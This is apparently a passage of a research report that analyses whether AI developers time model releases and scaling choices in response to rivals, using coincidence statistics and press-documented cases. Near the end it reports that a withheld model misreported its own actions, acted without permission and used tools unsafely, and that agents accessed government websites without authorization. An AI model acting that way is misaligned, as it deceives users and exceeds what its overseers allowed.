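| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 (0.36) | 4 (2.5) | 5 (5.4) |
| OpenAI and Google | 0 (0.42) | 3 (2.9) | 8 (6.2) |
| Anthropic and Google | 0 (0.34) | 3 (2.4) | 5 (5.1) |
| All three pairs of companies | 2 (1.1) | 10 (7.8) | 18 (16.7) |

OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the same day twice. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight models and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. If chance alone would produce an average of 0.36 such days, the probability of two or more is about 5%.

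But developers favor some days of the week. None of these releases was on a weekend, and 33 of the 44 release days were Tuesdays or Thursdays. If the releases were spread evenly over weekdays only, the expected number of same-day launches by OpenAI and Anthropic would rise to 0.5. With each company's actual mix of weekdays, it rises to 0.69, and chance would produce two or more same-day launches about 15% of the time. For all three pairs of companies combined, the expected number is 2.2, almost exactly the actual number.

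Developers' habit of releasing on certain weekdays does not affect the three-day count, because a release day and the three days on either side always cover one full week. It slightly affects the seven-day count, which includes the weekday of the release three times. Adjusting for this brings the expected seven-day count for all three pairs to just under 18, and the actual count was 18.

Adding Meta and xAI does not change the conclusion. It adds two same-day launches: Anthropic and xAI on February 17, 2026, and OpenAI and Meta on July 9. The total is then four, compared with about three expected from weekday habits alone.

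Extending the period could make the evidence look stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day again on September 22, 2026, as 新智元 reports. A count ending that day has three same-day launches, against 0.9 expected by chance, and the probability of three or more is about 6%. But ending on the day of a coincidence makes any count look unusual. A fair test would fix the end date before anyone knew the launch dates.

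### Shifting one company's calendar

The formula assumes that each developer's releases are scattered at random, but a company may avoid launching two models in the same week or follow a big release with smaller ones. Random shifting tests for coincidences while preserving such patterns. It moves all of one company's dates by the same amount, wraps any that pass the end of the period around to the beginning, and counts the coincidences again. Repeating this many times shows how often coincidences happen when any real link between the companies' dates is broken. *Independence tests of general spatial point processes based on characteristic functions* (2026) says this is still the standard way to test whether two sets of events are independent.

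Moving Anthropic's dates by whole weeks also preserves its weekday habits. Without the last three days of July 2026, when none of the three companies released anything, the period is exactly 82 weeks long, which allows 81 shifts. Nine of them produce at least two same-day launches with OpenAI, so the actual result is fairly ordinary.

If Anthropic had released everything 12 weeks earlier, it would have launched on the same day as OpenAI four times: February 27 and November 13, 2025, and March 5 and March 17, 2026. Commentators would surely have seen a pattern in these coincidences.

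*Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* (2019) shows that wrapping breaks up patterns where the end of the data meets the beginning, which can make this method find links too often. Shifting also doesn't preserve seasons, since it can move a spring launch to Christmas. With less than two years of data, too few shifts keep every release in its own season.

### Who goes first

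A count of close pairs does not distinguish a release just before a rival's from one just after. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that does. It measures the share of one kind of event that followed another kind within a set time, then compares this with the share expected by chance.

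Donges and colleagues tested it on 3,468 floods and 1,152 epidemics from 1950 to 2009. An epidemic followed about 7% of floods within a month in the same country, more than chance would explain. They also found a link between floods and epidemics nine to 13 months later, but warned that it might just reflect the rainy season. If both happen in most rainy seasons, this year's flood will tend to come about a year before next year's epidemic without causing it.

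In AI, five of OpenAI's 16 release days fell on the same day as an Anthropic release or in the seven days after one. By this method, chance alone would produce an average of 2.7 such days, and would produce five or more about 11% of the time. Two of Anthropic's 13 release days fell on the same day as an OpenAI release or in the seven days after one, compared with an expected 2.6.

Among releases within a week of each other, excluding same-day launches, Anthropic went before OpenAI in all three pairs, OpenAI went before Google in six of eight, and Google went before Anthropic in four of five. Each company seems to follow another in a circle, which is more likely to be chance than a system of leaders and followers. It is therefore doubtful that OpenAI responds to Anthropic more than Anthropic does to OpenAI.

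### When a release temporarily speeds up a rival

One developer's release could influence the timing of another's a week or more later. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) reviews a family of models, introduced by Alan Hawkes in 1971, in which one event makes others more likely for a while. In a mutually exciting version, OpenAI's daily chance of releasing a model would jump when Anthropic released one, then gradually return to normal.

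OpenAI averaged 0.028 releases a day (16 in 577 days). Suppose each Anthropic release doubled this rate at first, and the increase then faded to 37% of its initial size after a week. Each Anthropic release would lead to about 0.19 extra OpenAI releases (0.028 × 7), with about 0.12 of these in the first week. Thirteen Anthropic releases would therefore add 1.6 close pairs to the 5.4 expected by chance.

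This would be a substantial reaction but nearly impossible to detect, because the number of close pairs can easily differ from its expected value by two or more by chance. Influence and a shared cause would also be indistinguishable in this model, because a busy conference season that raised both companies' release rates would produce much the same pattern as a race.

Some developers may also delay a model for a few days so that a rival's launch does not overshadow it, as film studios do. If OpenAI rushed to match Anthropic's launches half the time and avoided them the other half, the number of close releases might look no different from chance, even though OpenAI was watching Anthropic closely.

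### The wait after a record

A new model that beats all others should put the most pressure on rivals. Epoch AI lists 11 releases by the three companies that set a record on its index between March 2025 and June 2026. The table shows how long it took one of the other two companies to release anything after each one.

| Record-setting release | Date | Next release by one of the other two | Wait in days |
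|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 31, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 14 |
| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 |
| o3-pro | Jun 10, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash update | 7 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash update | 49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Oct 7, 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 18, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Dec 11, 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Feb 5, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 |
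| GPT-5.4 Pro | Mar 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 42 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Apr 23, 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Jun 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 30 |

The average wait was 18 days, and the average gap between the rivals' releases was about 20 days. This difference doesn't show that the rivals hurried, because a record usually comes partway through a gap, so the wait covers only the rest of that gap.

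The wait from a record to a rival's next release should be compared with the wait from a random day. Suppose the rival alternates between gaps of 10 and 30 days. A random day is three times as likely to fall in a long gap, where the average wait is 15 days, as in a short one, where it is five. The average wait is therefore 12.5 days. A rival that ignored records would still release its next model that soon after one, on average, even though its average gap is 20 days.

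For these companies, the average wait from a random day to the next release was 16 days, so rivals took about two days longer than usual to release something after a record. That difference means little, because the waits after records ranged from one to 49 days. The longest followed GPT-5, which doesn't fit well with the simple idea that a new record makes everyone rush. A shared cause, the US government's restrictions on new frontier models that June, may also have lengthened the wait after Claude Fable 5.

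*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) calculates the same kind of wait for a different purpose. It proposes that researchers commit to running a study on whichever model comes out next, so that they cannot choose a model that gives the answer they want. For its selection of models, released from August 2025 to May 2026, the wait from a random day to the next release averaged 14.5 days, with a median of 10.3.

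These comparisons count all rival releases equally, even though a small update to Gemini Flash is a weak competitive response to GPT-5. A larger sample would make it possible to count only flagship releases.

### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

With so few releases, failing to find a cluster is weak evidence that developers ignore each other. Across the three pairs of companies combined, chance alone would produce an average of 7.8 releases within three days of each other. The actual number was ten, and chance would produce ten or more about a quarter of the time. There would have to be at least 14 for us to be reasonably confident that something other than chance was at work.

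If influence raised the expected number of close releases by half, to 11.7, the count would reach 14 only 29% of the time, so the test would usually miss the effect. Even if influence doubled the expected number, the test would miss the effect almost a third of the time. These figures treat each close pair as an independent event, which is only roughly true.

The data therefore count against the idea that developers routinely launch within days of each other because they are reacting to one another, but not against a few deliberate same-day launches or a modest tendency to hurry.

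### What is a release date?

The reliability of a coincidence count depends on its dates, which researchers define differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses the day a developer first announced a model. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, so applying that rule strictly would date it 117 days before its release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also uses announcement dates, which suits a study of investors because they can react before the product is available.

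Dates also depend on the product and the country. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days late, although software developers there could use it from the start. The date can also depend on the time zone. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, in universal time, when it was already July 17 in Shanghai.

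Epoch AI's list has some errors and inconsistencies. It gives January 2024 as the date for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and it gives different dates for Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, which Meta launched together. It also includes betas and previews, which do not always meet the definition of general release. *LLMLagBench* (2025) dates Grok 3 to February 19, 2025, seven weeks earlier than Epoch AI's date. It dates Claude 3 Opus to March 4, 2024, where Epoch AI has February 29. Epoch AI's date matches the version number in the model's name, which is not necessarily the day customers got access.

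Changing a release date by one day can substantially change a result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) studied how often academics test outdated models, and one of its comparisons included only models released within 90 days of each other. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers in that comparison, the two models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 was a day earlier, which put the models 91 days apart and excluded the pair. Using OpenAI's date reduced the typical capability gap from 12.6 points to 8.5.

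The result for same-day launches is just as fragile. One of the two coincidences would disappear if either company's date for August 5, 2025, were wrong by a day, or if the count left out OpenAI's open-weight models on the grounds that they are free to download and compete less directly with Claude. The count of releases within three days is much less sensitive to small errors.

### Conferences, holidays and the Lunar New Year

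Companies may choose similar release dates because they hold events at similar times of year. Google and Anthropic released models two days apart in May 2025, when both were holding developer conferences. Companies book venues for such events months ahead, so probably neither chose its date in response to the other's launch.

Holidays can also create clusters because companies pause releases at the same time. The three companies released nothing between December 17, 2025, and February 5, 2026. The longest gap between releases in the set of models used in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* also fell in that winter break. If the companies would never have launched in those seven weeks, their releases had to fit into fewer days, and the number expected by chance to fall within three days of each other rises from 7.8 to 8.5.

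The end of the summer may have had a similar effect in 2026. Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all released models between September 1 and September 3. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, Altman told CNBC that the burst of releases was partly due to everyone returning from summer vacation, and that all the companies were speeding up. Neither explanation requires one company to have copied another, though a business professor quoted in the same article said that developers were trying to keep up with their competitors.

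Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the calendar affects when Chinese developers release models. They describe a wave of releases around the 2026 Lunar New Year as the high point of a new, "culturally synchronized" pattern. Developers have reason to launch before the holiday because staff are about to leave and customers will have time to try new products.

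Epoch AI's list provides some evidence that Chinese developers' releases cluster before the Lunar New Year. From January to July 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai had 20 release days between them, or about two every three weeks. Three of those days fell in the week before the Lunar New Year on February 17: Z.ai's GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. If release days were spread at random at that rate, a given week would have three or more about 3% of the time.

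But that period has 30 weeks, so one such week would not be surprising. The same list has three release days by Chinese companies between April 20 and 24, with no comparable holiday to explain them. 新智元 counted flagship releases by four Chinese companies in each of the two clusters. For 2025, Epoch AI's list has only one Chinese release in the week before the holiday, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. The calendar in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* adds another, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek released R1 nine days before the holiday.

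Baciak and colleagues argue that the success of DeepSeek's R1 set off the new pattern. Other companies may have started launching before the Lunar New Year because DeepSeek had attracted so much attention by doing so. The clustering would then come from learning from a rival's success or competing for the same audience, even if it looked like a common shock. Baciak and colleagues proposed the effect after seeing the 2026 releases, so the next Lunar New Year, on February 6, 2027, will provide a fairer test.

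## Documented cases of one developer changing its plans because of another

Unlike dates alone, memos, executives' statements and reports of changed schedules can sometimes show why two developers launched in the same week. They show that OpenAI has moved staff between projects in response to rivals, and that it probably released at least one model days or weeks earlier than planned for the same reason. They also show that OpenAI withheld a model in September 2026 while Anthropic was releasing new ones.

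### Grading the evidence

The cases below fall into three grades:

- **A:** The developer's own statement or an internal document gives the reason for a change.
- **B:** Journalists report that a developer changed its schedule, or chose a date, because of a rival.
- **C:** Two releases came close together, and nothing else links them.

A company's own statements still warrant some suspicion. An executive who promises to speed up may be trying to reassure investors, and one who denies rushing may be worried about lawsuits. Statements are most credible when they embarrass the company or when someone can check them.

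How much the developer changed its plans also matters. Moving the launch of a finished model by a few minutes affects only publicity. But suppose a developer is due to finish testing a model on September 1 and plans to launch it on September 15. If it launches on September 8 because of a rival's plans, customers get the same model a week early. If it launches on August 25, it has to drop a week of testing.

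| Date | Episode | Grade | What the rival probably changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o the day before Google's conference | B | The week, and perhaps the time for testing |
| January 27, 2025 | Altman promises earlier releases after DeepSeek-R1 | A | Priorities, but no known release date |
| December 2025 | OpenAI declares a "code red" after Gemini 3, then releases GPT-5.2 | A for priorities, B for the date | The week, and perhaps some final improvements |
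| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex come out minutes apart | B | The hour |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 follows Claude Opus 4.7 by a week | C | Nothing known |
| July 2026 | Five developers release models in 16 days | C | Nothing known |
| September 22, 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol come out within hours | C | Nothing known, though perhaps the prices |
| September 28, 2026 | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | A | Nothing: OpenAI's own tests decided |

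Nearly all the well-documented cases involve OpenAI. It may react to rivals more than other developers do, but its changes of plan are also easier to document because Altman posts about his plans and reporters have many sources inside the company. The documented cases probably also make racing look more common than it is, because reporters seldom cover a company that hears of a rival's launch and keeps its own date.

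### GPT-4o and Google's 2024 conference

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Google had published the conference date weeks earlier, so OpenAI could have scheduled its launch to come first using only public information.

That September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to present the model before the conference and draw attention away from Google, and that staff had only nine days for additional safety tests. If so, the conference set a deadline that affected the model's readiness as well as its publicity.

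A developer can announce a product before a rival does without having all of it ready. OpenAI let customers use GPT-4o for text and images the week of the announcement, but most paying subscribers had to wait until September for the new voice mode, which had featured heavily in the presentation.

### A promise to bring releases forward

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost much less. A week later, shares in technology and energy companies fell, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive and promised "much better models" (Axios, *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models*, 2025). In the same post, quoted by The Hill, he welcomed the competition and said "we will pull up some releases."

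This is direct evidence, since the head of a company said publicly that it would release products earlier because of a named rival. In December 2025, he told Fortune (2025) that DeepSeek had also set off a "code red", an internal emergency in which staff drop other work.

A release whose date changed is much harder to find. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had already presented, but o3 did not come out until April. The smaller o3-mini came out at the end of January, as Altman had planned on January 17, three days before R1's release, when he posted that the model was final and would ship in about two weeks.

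Altman may have had other products in mind. Outsiders don't know the original release dates of those products, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI kept the promise. The post was easy to make, and it reassured customers and investors on a day when many of them were wondering whether OpenAI had lost its lead.

### The code red after Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. On December 1, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, and told them to delay work on advertising and AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) attributed this account to people familiar with the matter and to an earlier report on the memo. Goldman (2025) recalled that Google had declared its own code red three years earlier in response to ChatGPT.

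OpenAI confirmed the code red. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) reported in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that it would last eight weeks and that OpenAI had also postponed an expansion of its shopping features. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, described a code red as a way to put resources into one area and decide what could wait. Altman told Fortune that he expected to declare one or two a year "for a long time".

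It is well established that Gemini 3 changed OpenAI's priorities, but OpenAI wasn't herding. ChatGPT's website lost visitors in November while Gemini's gained 14%, so OpenAI had its own reasons to improve ChatGPT and did not need to infer anything from Google's choices.

Gemini 3 may also have changed the release date of GPT-5.2, which came out on December 11, but the evidence is less certain. The Verge's Tom Warren, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model later in December but brought the date forward because of pressure from competitors. 9to5Mac relayed his report that the new date was December 9. If the original date was in December, the model came out at most 20 days early. Warren added, in a passage reproduced by TechYes, that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements.

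OpenAI disputed part of this. Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives also told reporters that it would be wrong to see GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, and Simo denied that they had rushed it (Axios, 2025, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*). OpenAI was then facing several lawsuits and accusations that it rushed unsafe models to market, so it had a reason to make these denials whether or not they were true.

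Both accounts could be mostly right, because a company can build a model for months and still bring its launch forward at the end. Several facts suggest that GPT-5.2 was nearly finished when Altman declared the emergency:

- The memo itself said that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, according to Goldman.
- Selected customers had been testing GPT-5.2 for "several weeks" when it came out. Kahn inferred that OpenAI had completed it before the memo, which Altman sent only ten days before the launch.
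- The model's knowledge ended on August 31, 2025, as *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* noted. This suggests that OpenAI had collected most of the training data long before Gemini 3 came out.

Gemini 3 came out 23 days before GPT-5.2, so "several weeks" of testing could have begun just before or after Gemini 3's release. The customers may also have tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI released.

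Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone the launch so that they could improve GPT-5.2 (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*). Bellan did not say whether they wanted more safety testing or just a better product. Most likely, Google's release changed the week GPT-5.2 came out and perhaps left it slightly less polished, but did not cause OpenAI to build it.

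OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about three months after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 only a month after that. Simo told Axios that the company works on several models at a time, so the short gap does not mean that it developed or tested GPT-5.2 in a month.

The emergency sped up some products and slowed others, but it did not make OpenAI release everything it could. On the day GPT-5.2 came out, OpenAI said that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would miss its December date because the company was still working out how to tell teenagers from adults.

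OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January with another big product update. In the meantime, Altman said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Bellan mentioned reports that the January update would be a model with better images and a better personality. The Epoch AI list used for the earlier counts has no OpenAI release between December 11 and February 5, which suggests that the model did not ship on schedule.

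### Fifteen minutes on February 5, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work, minutes later. Both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, but Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier, according to *OpenAI launches new agentic coding model* (Ropek, 2026). Deep News' *AI Programming Battle Ignites as OpenAI and Anthropic Simultaneously Launch New Models* also gave 10 a.m. as Anthropic's planned time.

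This is the clearest known case of a developer changing the hour of a launch, though neither account establishes how the companies chose the same time. OODA Loop wrote that OpenAI had timed its announcement to match Anthropic's, in a week when the two were also preparing competing Super Bowl advertisements. Its account deserves some caution because it said the launch was on a Wednesday, when it was on a Thursday. Ten in the morning is a common launch time for California software companies, so the shared hour was not very surprising once both had chosen that Thursday, whether by chance or because of a leak.

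Nobody can build, test or repair a model in 15 minutes, so the change could only have affected publicity. It did, since the headline on Ropek's article presented OpenAI as launching "only minutes after" Anthropic. Both models must have been ready, or nearly ready, before either company could have reacted to the other's schedule.

Altman, however, wrote that OpenAI was able to release GPT-5.3-Codex sooner because staff had used the model to help build it. If so, a developer can shorten the time between models without a rival prompting it to.

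### Close launches in April, July and September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* noted the short interval but did not report that either company had changed its date. Some employees at the chipmaker Nvidia had tested GPT-5.5 for several weeks before the release, so OpenAI had a working model before Opus 4.7 came out.

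OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 to paying subscribers first. Software developers building it into their own products had to wait while OpenAI added protections against its use in cyberattacks. This could be seen as a hurried launch of an unfinished product or as a cautious release in stages. In either case, OpenAI did not time access for all its customers around Anthropic's launch.

Anthropic had influenced OpenAI more gradually. Axios reported that OpenAI executives had called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call" and had shifted their strategy toward business customers. This is good evidence that Anthropic changed what OpenAI was trying to sell, but it does not explain why OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on that Thursday.

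The July releases were more spread out. OpenAI and Meta released models on July 9, and Moonshot, Google and Anthropic had released theirs by July 24, when Claude Opus 5 came out. No statement or reported schedule change links these releases. The US government's restrictions on new frontier models in June may have delayed some launches until July, in which case part of the clustering had a common outside cause.

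On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *What AI slowdown?*, Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported that the launches came within hours of each other and called this a sign of "heated rivalry", but did not report that either company had moved its launch. OpenAI often follows a flagship model with cheaper versions, and it had released its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, less than three weeks earlier, so Sol and Luna were likely to appear around then anyway.

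A rival could more easily have influenced the prices. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI charged software developers half the promotional price it was already charging for GPT-5.6. An economist quoted in the same article called this a price war. A company can change a price on the morning of a launch, so pricing is one of the few ways it can respond to a rival within hours. But there is no evidence that either company changed its prices in response to the other that day.

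The launches came ten days after both companies' leaders had called for slower development of the most advanced models. Neither model was a major advance over existing ones, so the launches did not directly contradict those calls. Anthropic said that it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment testing yet (tests of whether a model behaves as people intend) and that outside groups had also evaluated it. If that is accurate, Anthropic did not release a half-tested model in response to OpenAI.

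### The model that OpenAI withheld

Six days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) first reported the decision and called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less consistently honest with users about what it had done, and more often went ahead with a task without asking permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. These changes may be related, since Jain said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over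 security concerns*).

Beaumont described the decision as a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on making later, more capable models safer. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, and CBS News, in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, also said that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. The company gave up this version but continued developing the product line.

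OpenAI's executives accepted their testers' findings even though Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 a few days earlier and promised two more models within weeks. By contrast, Alder's executives in the invented example made the mistake of overruling their testers because a rival was about to launch. The evidence about OpenAI is strong, because a named official described specific failures and the company gave up a launch it wanted.

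But several circumstances made it easier to wait:

- OpenAI already had a new flagship on sale. It had released GPT-6 Astra in early September, then Sol and Luna, as Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, recounted.
- Governments were watching closely. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.
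- OpenAI had other products to launch. At its developer conference on September 29 it presented the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and an agent called Dots, the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, reported. By OpenAI's account, Sol nearly matched the withheld model at programming and using computers, for a fifth of the price.

The same article quoted analysts who thought withholding the model made commercial sense, because OpenAI could lose large customers and face penalties after a data breach or a destructive incident. OpenAI may therefore have acted in its own interest as well as for safety. It withheld the model despite competition, but a developer with an outdated flagship and no substitute to sell would have found that much harder.

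OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Other developers may have withheld models without outsiders finding out, so there could be far more cases than we know of.

### Long gaps between releases

Developers sometimes go months without responding to a rival's release with one of their own. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It released no other model on Epoch AI's list in those 73 days, although OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in that time. The gap between Anthropic's releases in February and May 2025 was even longer, at 87 days, and during it Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3.

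The longest gap between Google's releases on that list was 100 days, from June 17 to September 25, 2025, and GPT-5 came out in the middle of it. But the list makes Google look less active than it was, because it leaves out products like Nano Banana, an image generator Google released in August. Nano Banana became so popular that OpenAI made image generation a priority in its code red.

These gaps suggest that a developer doesn't have to answer every important launch with one of its own. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because a developer may release nothing when its next model isn't good enough, as seems to have happened with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. OpenAI showed restraint more clearly when it postponed its open-weight model to run more safety tests.

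A developer can respond quickly to a rival with a new model only if that model is nearly ready. OpenAI could release GPT-5.2 just 23 days after Gemini 3 because it had been working on the model for months. Without that earlier work, the code red could have led to a price cut, a new feature or a promise in that time, but probably not a new frontier model.

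## Do developers copy each other's scaling choices?

A developer's scaling choices are how much computing power to buy and how to use it, and it makes them long before it picks a release date. It can train a bigger model, use more data, or do more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. It can also let the finished model work longer on each answer. Developers have moved together to a new scaling method at least twice since 2020, mostly because they had seen evidence that it worked, but their spending on data centers is harder to explain.

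### From bigger models to more data

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Researchers count its training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches the model to predict the next token. It takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data.

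In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as size, data and computing power grow. They also worked out how to divide a growing budget. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make its model about 5.4 times bigger but use only 1.9 times as much data. Several developers then built very large models:

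| Model | Published | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

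Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a developer should train a model 3.2 times bigger on 3.2 times the data. They trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the data. Chinchilla scored about 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%, and took less computing power to run.

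According to one of the team's formulas, limited data hurt Gopher more than limited size did. The formula puts the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens at 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28. The first term is the error that no model can avoid, the second is the loss added by limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. For Gopher, limited size adds 0.05 and limited data adds 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16.

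### Was the first consensus a cascade?

Developers mostly made the same mistake because they relied on the same published paper. This doesn't fit a cascade, which needs hidden evidence, because any developer with enough chips could check the paper's evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues thought the earlier team had gone wrong by using one training schedule for runs of every length. Porian and colleagues (2024) later blamed other technical details, such as leaving out the computation in a model's last layer.

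The repeated figure of 300 billion tokens looks more like copying. Scaling up from GPT-3 by the 2020 rule would have meant training Gopher on about 360 billion tokens and Megatron-Turing on about 450 billion, but their developers used 300 billion and 270 billion. They may have treated GPT-3's figure as a safe default, but they may also have wanted a fair comparison with GPT-3 or lacked the computing power for a longer run.

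Developers abandoned the consensus after one convincing public result, but that can happen after either a cascade or ordinary learning. Better evidence of a cascade would be a case where a developer's own experiments favored more data but it built the bigger model anyway, and nobody appears to have documented one. DeepMind followed the consensus with Gopher, then ran the experiments that overturned it and acted on the results.

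Developers also did not all settle on 20 tokens per parameter. In 2024 Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. This ratio is inefficient if the only goal is the best model for a given training budget. But a small model is much cheaper to run, so the extra training can save money overall once enough people use it.

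### How reasoning models spread

The second change moved computing power away from pretraining. When the EU was drafting its AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of the computing power used in training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, relied much more on reinforcement learning and on working through a problem at length before answering. Rivals followed within months:

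| Model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, first version | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, second version | January 21, 2025 | 131 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |

The last three dates come from Epoch AI's list. Google labeled both of its versions experimental, so neither was a full general release.

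At least two of these rivals had started before September. In February 2024, DeepSeek described the reinforcement learning method that it later used for R1. In August, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that a small model given more time could beat one 14 times its size on some problems. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not say when its work began. He wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic was among the companies that had found large gains from this kind of training in 2024.

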